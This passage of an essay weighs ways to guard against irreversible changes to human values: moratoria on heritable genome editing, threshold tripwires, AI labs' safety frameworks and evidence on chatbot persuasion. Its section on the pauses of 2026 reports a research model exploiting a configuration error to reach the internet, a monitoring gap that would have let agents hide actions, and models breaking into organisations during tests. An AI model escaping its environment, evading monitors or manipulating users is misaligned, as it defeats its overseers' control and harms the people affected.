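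Even a good ban may need improving. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and forced labour except as a punishment for crime. Voters in Colorado removed a similar exception from their state constitution in 2018, and several other states have since done the same. An AI that enforced the 1865 text would have preserved the exception along with the ban.

Whether a law lapses or stays in force by default should depend on which mistake would be worse. If parliament is too divided to renew a new power over people, it can pass the power again next year, but if a ban on slavery lapsed for the same reason, people might be enslaved in the meantime, and no later vote could give them those years back. Sunset clauses suit the new power, while the ban needs a high threshold for repeal and an easier route for extending its protection. Lawmakers would still argue about which changes extend that protection,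 and an opponent of the ban could try to present a repeal as an improvement. A court would have to judge these disputes, and later generations would need some lawful way to overrule it.

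## Moratoria on heritable genome editing

A reversibility requirement is hard to apply to an embryo because the child would have no way to undo the edit later. Scientists worried about heritable genome editing have instead called repeatedly for a moratorium since 2015, which makes this the best-documented attempt to delay a permanent change to future people.

### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

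Most gene editing treats someone who is already ill. The sickle-cell treatment Casgevy, which US regulators approved in 2023, changes a patient's blood stem cells. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes how doctors in Philadelphia changed one letter of the DNA in the liver cells of a baby boy with a rare metabolic disorder. Edits like these may last for life, but the patient's children won't inherit them.

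Heritable editing changes almost every cell of the child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's own children may inherit the edit. Suppose Ruth is so pleased with her implant that she asks for an edit to make her daughter trusting too. Ruth could have refused her implant, but her daughter can't refuse the edit. The lack of consent doesn't settle the matter, since no child agrees to the genes she inherits naturally, and parents routinely consent to treatment for sick babies. But those parents are choosing for one child who needs help, while Ruth would be choosing for a healthy daughter and perhaps for great-grandchildren.

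The edit might disappear from Ruth's family by chance or through embryo selection, but removing it from a whole population would be much harder. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging molecular ways of undoing an edit challenge the long-standing prohibition on heritable editing. These methods could make a change temporary for a family. They would do less for Ruth's daughter, because her brain would have developed with the edit long before she was old enough to object.

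### Ten years of asking people to wait

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers' closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), calls it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers have resolved the safety questions and there is "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. The organisers supported continuing laboratory research on embryos and body cells, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. They also called for regular review of whether to allow heritable editing in patients.

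The US academies were more encouraging in 2017, concluding that heritable editing might one day be acceptable to prevent serious diseases, under tight restrictions. Alta Charo, who co-chaired their committee, summed up its view of other uses as "No enhancement" (KEDT, *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017).

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He said a third baby was on the way. There is still no proof that the edit protects anyone, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A court found him guilty of "illegal medical practice", jailed him for three years and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension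 of heritable human genome editing*.

The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) describes a two-stage plan. Governments would first publicly declare that they wouldn't allow any clinical use for around five years. After that, each country could choose its own rules but would have to act openly. According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, the group wanted a country to approve a use only if the medical case was compelling and its society broadly agreed, and they preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty. Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the editing tool CRISPR, declined to sign. She thought it was "a bit late" for a moratorium and that there might be better ways to stop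 people implanting edited embryos.

If governments had begun a five-year moratorium in March 2019, it would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year one. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the science isn't safe enough and the world lacks the regulation and ethical consensus to proceed. The organisations want stronger legal bans on clinical use, and want to deny equipment, money and academic rewards to people who pursue unsanctioned work. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that their call has no legal force, but they hope legislatures will follow it.

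The Alliance has more than 400 members, many of them working on treatments that edit body cells, and it warns that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. This stake in the outcome partly explains why the call for a moratorium came from this industry, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

In November 2025 the three organisations restated their position in response to companies that wanted to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* mentions the ten-year period only when it gives the title of the earlier call. Under the restated position, heritable editing is to stay off-limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical reason and evidence of safety across several generations.

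| Call | What it would suspend | What it leaves free | What would end it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statement, 2015 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Laboratory work on embryos; editing of body cells | Resolved safety questions and broad consensus on the particular use | Only national governments, through their own laws |
| *Nature* call, 2019 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Research that transfers no embryo to a uterus; editing of body cells | About five years, then national decisions subject to conditions | Governments that made the pledge |
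| Ten-year call, May 2025 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Editing of body cells | Ten years | Legislatures, funders and suppliers, if they agreed |
| Restatement, November 2025 | Clinical use of heritable editing | Editing of body cells | Governance, medical need and multigenerational safety data | Regulators, funders and journals, if they agreed |

### A date or a set of conditions

If a moratorium has a fixed end date, everyone knows when that date arrives, and supporters have to make their case again, although there is no guarantee that anyone will have learned anything by then. Conditions for ending a moratorium are tied to what people want to know, but somebody has to decide when the conditions have been met, and none of these calls names a body to do it.

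The demand for consensus is especially vague. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports a survey on embryo research in which majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported some use of genome editing in embryos. A supporter of editing could call majorities in three countries a broad societal consensus, and an opponent could reply that consensus means nearly everyone. As long as nobody specifies what share of people must agree, a determined minority can keep the condition unmet indefinitely.

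The safety conditions are clearer but may take longer than ten years to meet. The three organisations want data from several generations of monkeys. Rhesus monkeys take roughly four years to reach breeding age, so raising three generations to adulthood would take about 13 years. The organisations say that even then, applying the results to people would be uncertain and the ethical concerns would remain.

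The end date has already begun to move back. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt (2026) oppose heritable editing "for at least the next 10 years", and also until there are robust legal frameworks and a consensus. Both attended the meeting that produced the 2025 call. Ten years from their article ends in 2036 rather than 2035. They may only have been repeating a familiar phrase, but if each new call restarts the ten years, the moratorium becomes a ban.

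A better moratorium would have both an expiry date and conditions for lifting it. On that date, a named body would have to publish which conditions were still unmet and what research could meet them. Legislators could then extend the moratorium, but only by a fresh vote and for a shorter period. The 2019 plan came closest to this. It also explicitly protected embryo research, which matters because waiting has quasi-option value only if people learn something in the meantime. The 2025 threats to funding and equipment could discourage that research if institutions interpret them broadly.

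### Objections that research could answer

Some reasons for waiting are about safety. Older CRISPR methods cut both strands of DNA, which can sometimes make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer technique, changes a single letter of DNA. In 2026 Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli's at Columbia both used it on donated embryos and found that it reduced the risk of chromosome damage. But in some embryos the edit reached only some of the cells, a problem known as mosaicism, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the genome.

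Mosaicism is hard to rule out because a clinic can test a few cells from an embryo, but testing all of them would destroy it. If the edit missed the cells that form the liver, a child meant to be free of liver disease might still get it. Laboratory research also has limits. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that a trial of a pregnancy requires a pregnancy and a child.

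Other objections would apply even if the technique were perfectly safe. Critics fear that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, that the practice would revive eugenics, and that it would make life worse for disabled people. Research can inform some of these worries; for instance, a country could find out whether public funding would keep access fair. But research can't resolve the objection that no parent should design a child, which supports a ban rather than a moratorium.

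Hardly any of the official calls for a moratorium mention the danger that concerns Ruth's daughter. They discuss disease, inequality and enhancement in general, but don't single out edits that might change how a person forms her values. The moratorium would delay those edits only because it covers all heritable editing. If regulators one day approve editing for Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, the general moratorium will be over, and the rule against enhancement will have to prevent edits that affect how people form their values.

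That rule may not be clear enough. KEDT reports that an edit to prevent muscular dystrophy might also make healthy people stronger. Edits to prevent depression pose the same difficulty. A clinic could describe an edit that made a child more cheerful as prevention, even though cheerful people may be less inclined to notice that something is wrong. A separate and longer delay for edits aimed at temperament or judgement would make sense, whatever medical purpose the clinic gave.

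### How much could an edit change a disposition?

Most human dispositions depend on very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, as well as on upbringing and luck, but editing might eventually be able to change them. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, January 2025), Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell, Loïc Yengo and Julian Savulescu modelled the effects of editing several variants at once. They calculated that a fairly small number of edits could greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and depression. They called the idea speculative but thought it could become feasible within about thirty years.

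Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell published a sceptical commentary alongside it. A variant statistically linked to a disease may only be near the one that causes it. Many variants affect several traits, so an edit that lowers one risk can raise another. Making many edits to one embryo has also not been proven safe.

These objections apply more strongly to personality. According to Wits University, Michèle Ramsay and Janine Scholefield told a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 that researchers don't know which combinations of variants to edit even for common diseases. They said proposals to enhance intelligence or personality face similar limits.

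Suppose scientists had identified 100 variants that make people more trusting, and that each extra copy raised trust by 0.02 standard deviations (these numbers are invented). An average embryo would already have half of the possible copies. Adding the missing copies of ten variants would raise the child's trust by 0.2 standard deviations, from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, a difference her mother might not notice. Editing all 100 variants would raise it to about the 98th percentile if the effects added up. But if each edit carried a 1% risk of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 63%.

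So the small effect of each gene is less of an obstacle than the fact that nobody knows the right variants or can safely make a hundred edits. Both of those limits could change. Trust is also a fairly crude target. Williams syndrome shows that genes can make someone strikingly ready to approach strangers, but a trusting girl might still learn from being swindled. To change how she forms her values, an edit would have to affect something like her willingness to reconsider, and nobody knows which variants would do that.

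### Children who never disagree with their parents

MacAskill worries that designing children to agree with their parents would end the renewal of moral views from one generation to the next. Even a small increase in agreement would matter over time. If nine in ten children in a religious community keep their parents' creed and nobody rejoins, 35% of the tenth generation will still hold it. If 99.9% of children kept it, 99% of the tenth generation would. Parents who value obedience would also have the strongest motive to design obedient children, who would in turn want the same for theirs.

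Gene editing seems poorly suited to passing on specific beliefs. No genetic variant makes someone believe a creed, so parents would have to choose something like general deference, and a deferential child might defer to a teacher the parents detest. MacAskill's full scenario requires more than embryo editing as scientists now understand it, but a milder version does not. If many parents slightly reduced their children's readiness to question authority, whoever controlled the schools would find the next generation easier to persuade.

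A moratorium on editing would not stop parents from choosing among unedited embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) notes that companies already screen embryos for traits such as IQ and height. Selection is weaker than editing because it can only pick from the combinations that two parents produce. But anyone concerned about the outlook of future generations has no reason to delay editing while ignoring selection.

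### Families who can't wait

Nicole Ezra, 38, has an inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths that can turn into cancer. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. She and her husband, Asaf, told NPR they had gone through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They got one, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. They have since invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to correct such mutations, and given it three affected embryos for research.

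Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, says that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases and that it would be unethical not to pursue a technique that could be proved safe. Her figure greatly overstates how many families need editing. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of it, so testing embryos is usually enough. Couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder are extremely rare.

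Still, the Ezras' case shows that an available alternative can fail. Each of their embryos has about an even chance of being unaffected, so a couple like them with only three embryos has a one-in-eight chance that all three carry the mutation. Editing might let such a couple use embryos they would otherwise discard. For now the moratorium does them little harm, because no clinic could offer editing safely anyway. It would do them much more harm if editing became safe in 2031 and governments extended the moratorium until 2041.

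Delay could also push the work abroad. Charo, who helped write the 2017 report, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. Cost would not be much of a barrier. According to Undark, before Lucas Harrington co-founded Preventive, a Californian embryo-editing company, he estimated that the procedure might cost only a few thousand dollars. Families who travelled for it could end up with less oversight than a cautious trial at home would have given them.

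### Who has complied

Investors are funding heritable genome editing before it is permitted. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and she then started Origin. She says she wants independent oversight and hopes to persuade Congress to change the law.

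Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to use edited embryos in a pregnancy. The ban is a kind of renewable moratorium, because it is part of an annual spending act and lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has kept doing. After He Jiankui's trial, China instead added rules on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code in 2021 and made some violations of the ethical norms for gene editing a crime, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*.

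South Africa's position has been less clear. Its research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. The council says that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act permits heritable editing as therapy, but lawyers still disagree about what the Act covers. A meeting in Pretoria ended without a decision. According to Wits University, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing.

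No one is publicly known to have followed He Jiankui's example, but the calls for a moratorium probably deserve little credit for this. He went ahead within three years of the 2015 statement without meeting either of its conditions, and there is little reason to think a fixed date would have stopped him. Laws, the threat of prison and the poor state of the technique may all have deterred others since. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, the country's health ministry called it premature, and he said he would wait for approval.

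The calls for a moratorium have probably helped by giving regulators something to cite. But they depend on scientists announcing their plans, as Rebrikov did, or on companies needing investors and a licence. People learned about the gene-edited twins because He Jiankui wanted them to know. If a clinic edited embryos secretly in a country that didn't monitor for it, the babies would look ordinary and their families would have strong reasons not to tell anyone.

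## Tripwires: pauses triggered by a measured threshold

A moratorium stops people from the start, whereas a tripwire lets them go ahead until a measurement crosses a set threshold. Under a tripwire, Ruth could have her implant tomorrow, unless measurements of the people who got theirs before her had already crossed the threshold.

### Five parts, and how each can fail

Suppose a regulator worries that trust implants stop people from learning when someone has cheated them. Its tripwire would need five parts. The figures are invented.

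| Part | A rule for trust implants | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The share of wearers who go on trusting an adviser who has cheated them | It misses the harm, or the manufacturer learns to pass the test |
| Threshold | 10 percentage points more than among people without implants | Too low, and false alarms are constant; too high, and most of the damage comes first |
| Response | Clinics stop new operations within a week; existing wearers keep their implants | It is too vague to stop anything, or so drastic that nobody dares to use it |
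| Who must act | The regulator, using results from an independent team | The seller decides, or several bodies wait for one another |
| Restart | An independent trial shows that a redesigned implant has closed the gap | Nobody set a condition, so the pause becomes a ban or ends when the seller feels ready |

The regulator should set the threshold early because people judge it differently once money depends on it. A manufacturer that agrees a 10-point gap would be alarming before any clinic has opened may argue that the same gap is normal after selling 50,000 implants. The regulator should define the response just as precisely, since a clinic can obey a rule to "review the situation" without cancelling any operations.

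Even a well-drafted tripwire triggers late if the harm is slow to appear. If the change in wearers takes two years to appear and clinics operate on 1,000 people a month, 24,000 people will have implants before the tripwire can trigger a pause. A cap on operations during those two years would limit the damage.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has used tripwires for decades. In many large trials, an independent monitoring board reviews the results so far at set intervals, while the doctors and patients still don't know who is getting the drug. Before the trial starts, the board and the researchers agree on a statistical boundary. If the results cross it, the board should consider recommending that the trial stop.

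The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, gave 16,608 women past menopause either combined hormone therapy or a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the study's monitoring board recommended stopping because the result for breast cancer had crossed a boundary set in advance and an overall index of harms and benefits also showed more harm than benefit. The therapy group had about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, a difference too small for any individual doctor to have noticed.

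The boundaries have to account for repeated checks. If researchers check a useless drug five times and stop whenever the result passes the usual 5% test of significance, they have about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake. One widely used method, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, sets a very strict threshold at first and loosens it at later checks. With five checks, stopping at the first requires a result that chance would produce about five times in a million, while the threshold at the last is close to the usual 5%.

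A second American trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, shows why the choice of measure matters. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. Two of the drugs suppressed the beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. A tripwire based on irregular heartbeats would not have detected the extra deaths, because the drugs reduced those heartbeats.

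Boards may continue past a boundary if other results favor continuing, and the sponsor usually makes the formal decision. But the sponsor can't easily dispute a threshold it accepted before anyone knew the results.

### Fish and bats

Environmental managers use similar rules, which they call decision triggers. On the American west coast, the main commercial fishery for Pacific sardine closes when the estimated stock falls below 150,000 tonnes. In 2015 the estimate was about 97,000 tonnes, and the fishery closed. Managers didn't have to argue about whether to act, because the rule already required the closure. It also set the condition for reopening, which was a larger stock. The threshold may have been too low, though, because the stock had already fallen by roughly nine-tenths since 2007 when the closure took effect.

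Researchers tracked the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, from the 1990s onwards, but nobody had decided in advance how low its numbers would have to fall to trigger catching the rest for captive breeding. The Australian government approved a rescue in mid-2009. In August the rescue team found a single bat, couldn't catch it, and last heard it on the 26th.

### What is missing for values

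Everyone in a heart trial agrees that death is bad, and a placebo group shows how many people would have died without the drug. The monitoring board doesn't sell the drug, and patients can stop taking it within a day. Sardine managers have no placebo group, but they agree on what they are measuring.

None of this is reliably available for changes in values. Ruth and her sister disagree about whether becoming more trusting is a harm at all. A comparison group is possible while few people have implants, but hard to find once nearly everyone uses the same AI assistants. Members of a monitoring board would probably use them too, so their standards might shift along with everyone else's. And a pause stops new exposure but may not restore people who have already changed, as with the patients who kept their improvement after their stimulators stopped.

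The best remaining hope is to measure something narrower than whether people's values are good. Ruth and her sister could agree that people should be able to notice a fraud, for the same reason that neither wants anyone to drug Ruth into an opinion.

### How often the alarm is wrong

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 rollouts of products that might affect people's values, and 100 of them are harmful. Its test catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. It will raise 80 correct alarms and 135 false ones, so about 37% of its alarms will be correct.

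If the regulator pauses every flagged rollout, it avoids harm in 80 cases and imposes a needless pause in 135. This is worthwhile only if the net benefit of a justified pause is at least 135/80, or about 1.7, times the loss from a needless one. The net benefit is the harm avoided minus the loss caused by the pause itself. If every pause causes the same loss, the full harm avoided in each justified case has to be at least about 2.7 times that loss.

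For a product that might leave people unable to reconsider anything, 1.7 is not demanding. But nearly two in three alarms would still be false, and companies would soon complain about them.

The same figures can be used to work out when a tripwire is the right choice. The test clears 785 rollouts, of which 20 are harmful. Pausing all 785 as well would be worthwhile only if pausing a harmful rollout prevented more than 38 times as much harm as a needless pause causes. Above that ratio, the regulator should pause every rollout, which amounts to a moratorium. Below a ratio of 1.7, it should ignore the test and let every rollout proceed. Between the two ratios, it should use the tripwire.

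This depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 1,000 rollouts are harmful, about 5% of alarms are correct. For pausing to be worthwhile, a correct pause must then avoid nearly 19 times as much harm as a needless pause causes.

Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks at the data do in a drug trial. If the regulator tests every month and the errors are independent, a harmless product has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. To keep that chance at 15%, the monthly false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.3%, and a test that strict would miss more of the harmful products.

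The regulator could require a second, independent and equally accurate test to confirm each alarm. False alarms would fall from 135 to about 20, and a confirmed alarm would be right 76% of the time. But the two tests together would catch 64 of the 100 harmful rollouts instead of 80. In practice, the tests might share a flaw, such as the same badly worded question, and then the second would add little. A sensible compromise would be to halt new sales for a few weeks after one alarm and require a longer pause only if a different kind of test confirmed the result.

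### Thresholds for manipulation

The closest thing to a tripwire on values is in the safety frameworks of AI companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has compared the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company describes dangers such as biological weapons and commits to checking whether its models are approaching a level of ability that could cause a catastrophe.

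OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of these dangers. In its first framework, from December 2023, it graded persuasion from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), but dropped the category in April.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and argued that many of the challenges it poses need society-wide solutions. The company said it would deal with persuasion through limits on political uses of its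 products, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

Dropping a threshold that nobody knows how to measure has some merit, because the threshold may only give false reassurance. But OpenAI's definition of severity would exclude almost any change in values. An assistant could leave fifty million people less able to change their minds without injuring any of them, and the economy might grow. The change could well be impossible to remedy, but that alone would not qualify it, because a danger has to meet all five criteria.

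OpenAI's Model Spec is no substitute for a tripwire because it sets a standard of conduct but no level of influence at which anything has to stop. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version says models should help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 text of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company labels the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

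Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments to test for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to explicit steering by a model, non-explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They study both how well the manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

But crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Google to pause. The company recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. Before Google releases the model externally, an internal body must accept a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. That body may consider whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Internal use and further development can continue meanwhile. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold for each danger. If a model crosses the alert threshold but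 Google judges that the real danger is still distant, the company may move that threshold.

Google says it doesn't demand stricter security here because the harm would come more slowly than in its other scenarios and society can defend itself. A slower pace helps only if somebody notices the harm in time, and people whose values have shifted may not. The threshold also covers what a model could do if someone misused it, rather than what ordinary use has already done to people.

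Other rules cover manipulation unevenly. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research, but none for manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation but leaves them to define what level of risk is unacceptable.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

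Anthropic, the maker of Claude, once had the best-known commitment to pause, a pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. But a tripwire that depends on the competition can fail to trigger a pause when companies are racing each other. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder version of the clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival.

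OpenAI's written promise was stronger. If a model reached the "Critical" level in a tracked category, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's model Astra had neared that level for cyberattacks and that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began a limited release that withheld the most dangerous abilities. The release may have been consistent with the original promise, which allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified safeguards. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, written the standard for safeguards and judged whether it had met that standard.

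OpenAI's best-documented pause began with an accident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

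No outside body had to approve the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs.

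Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a security incident had not caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

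So companies can pause, even at what OpenAI calls "a real competitive cost". But visible break-ins and escapes triggered most of these pauses, and no measure of human values triggered any. Break-ins are easier to detect because they leave logs and angry victims, while nobody contacts a company to report becoming harder to persuade.

Both companies have since asked for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, starting with proof that they can still monitor what their models do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't specify who would enforce this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard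 to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture what models gain from reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published. Even if they could, perplexity wouldn't show whether a model is changing its users' values, because a model can get much better at predicting text without changing them, or change them without getting much better.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to control its pace. Under his proposal, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays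 New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, which gives some idea of how long a company will wait without a law.

### What a regulator could count

A tripwire for values needs a different measure, and one candidate is diversity. Researchers could ask users and non-users of an assistant the same questions about honesty, family and religion every year, and raise the alarm if the users' answers were converging faster. A company could defeat this test by having its assistant push different people in different directions. The test would also fail to detect people's beliefs becoming unshakeable if those beliefs remained diverse.

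A tripwire based on diversity is also biased towards the status quo, since people sometimes converge because they have learned something. Opinion on slavery was far more varied in 1792 than it is today, so this tripwire would have been triggered as the abolitionists won. A fall in diversity may be a useful early sign, but it is a poor reason to stop a change on its own.

A regulator could instead measure how many users can stop. It might pay a random sample to go without a product for a month and count those who manage it. The company could make that month easy by offering a "light" version that does most of the same things, so the researchers would have to decide what counts as stopping. They would also need to avoid penalizing a product for being useful, since hardly anyone could give up electricity for a month. Comparing the product with things people already depend on would help, though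 it would make today's dependencies the standard. The test would also miss lasting changes in opinion, because someone might easily give up her assistant but keep every opinion she got from it.

The success rate of attempted reversals is a closer measure of what a reversibility requirement is meant to protect. But if the regulator counts only people who ask for a reversal, an implant that removes the wish to ask will show no failures. It would be better for a random fifth of early volunteers to agree before the operation that their device will be switched off for a month one year later, whatever they want by then. Independent assessors should examine them, since a clinic might count a reversal as successful just because the device was off.

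This measure is also biased, because it treats a return to the old outlook as success. If Ruth learned during the year that her neighbour was more reliable than she had thought, then even when the implant is off she should still lend him the car. So the assessors should test whether she can reconsider, rather than whether she has returned to her old outlook.

They could do that directly with a game played for small sums, in which a reliable partner starts to cheat halfway through. People with and without implants would play, and the regulator would compare how many in each group stopped trusting the partner. The manufacturer might tune its implants to make wearers wary only in the laboratory, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. Assessors would therefore have to vary the game and keep the details secret.

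To limit the bias towards the status quo, the alarm should sound only if wearers become worse at noticing the cheat, not if they become better. Someone would still have to define "better", because changing one's opinion of someone faster is not always an improvement. Few people would want an implant that made everyone drop a friend over one late repayment.

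## How AI assistants could change human values gradually

A regulator can count trust implants because a surgeon has to fit each one, but an AI assistant influences people in steps too small to count. Suppose Ruth never gets an implant but asks an assistant for help with most things, including what to tell the neighbour who wants to borrow her car.

The assistant could argue that she should lend it. It could leave the decision to her but draft her replies, so that over a year she sends a hundred messages that are friendlier than she would have written. It could remember that she has always been wary and keep giving advice that suits the person she was last year. It could learn what to advise from millions of users who have been taking its advice. Or it could give the neighbour a reliability score of 6.2 out of 10, and she might start thinking about the score instead of the neighbour.

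Researchers have tested persuasion and writing suggestions on people. They have studied the influence of past views and the feedback between users and chatbots mostly with equations and simulations. The evidence behind the worry about scores is largely anecdotal.

### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a chatbot or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the chatbots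 shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The chatbots seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones in each conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, that number fell to about 12, and the chatbots only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

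In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. The chatbots' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, a chatbot got people to give 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional canvassers got an extra 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

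Roughly a seventh of the chatbots' effect on opinions lasted. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an assistant someone uses every day. If the remaining 1.9 points were permanent, and the effects of ten conversations pushing the same way added up, the user's opinion would end up 19 points from where it began. Nobody has shown that the effects are permanent or that they add up, and later conversations might only repeat arguments the user has already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Their chatbots had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually lack.

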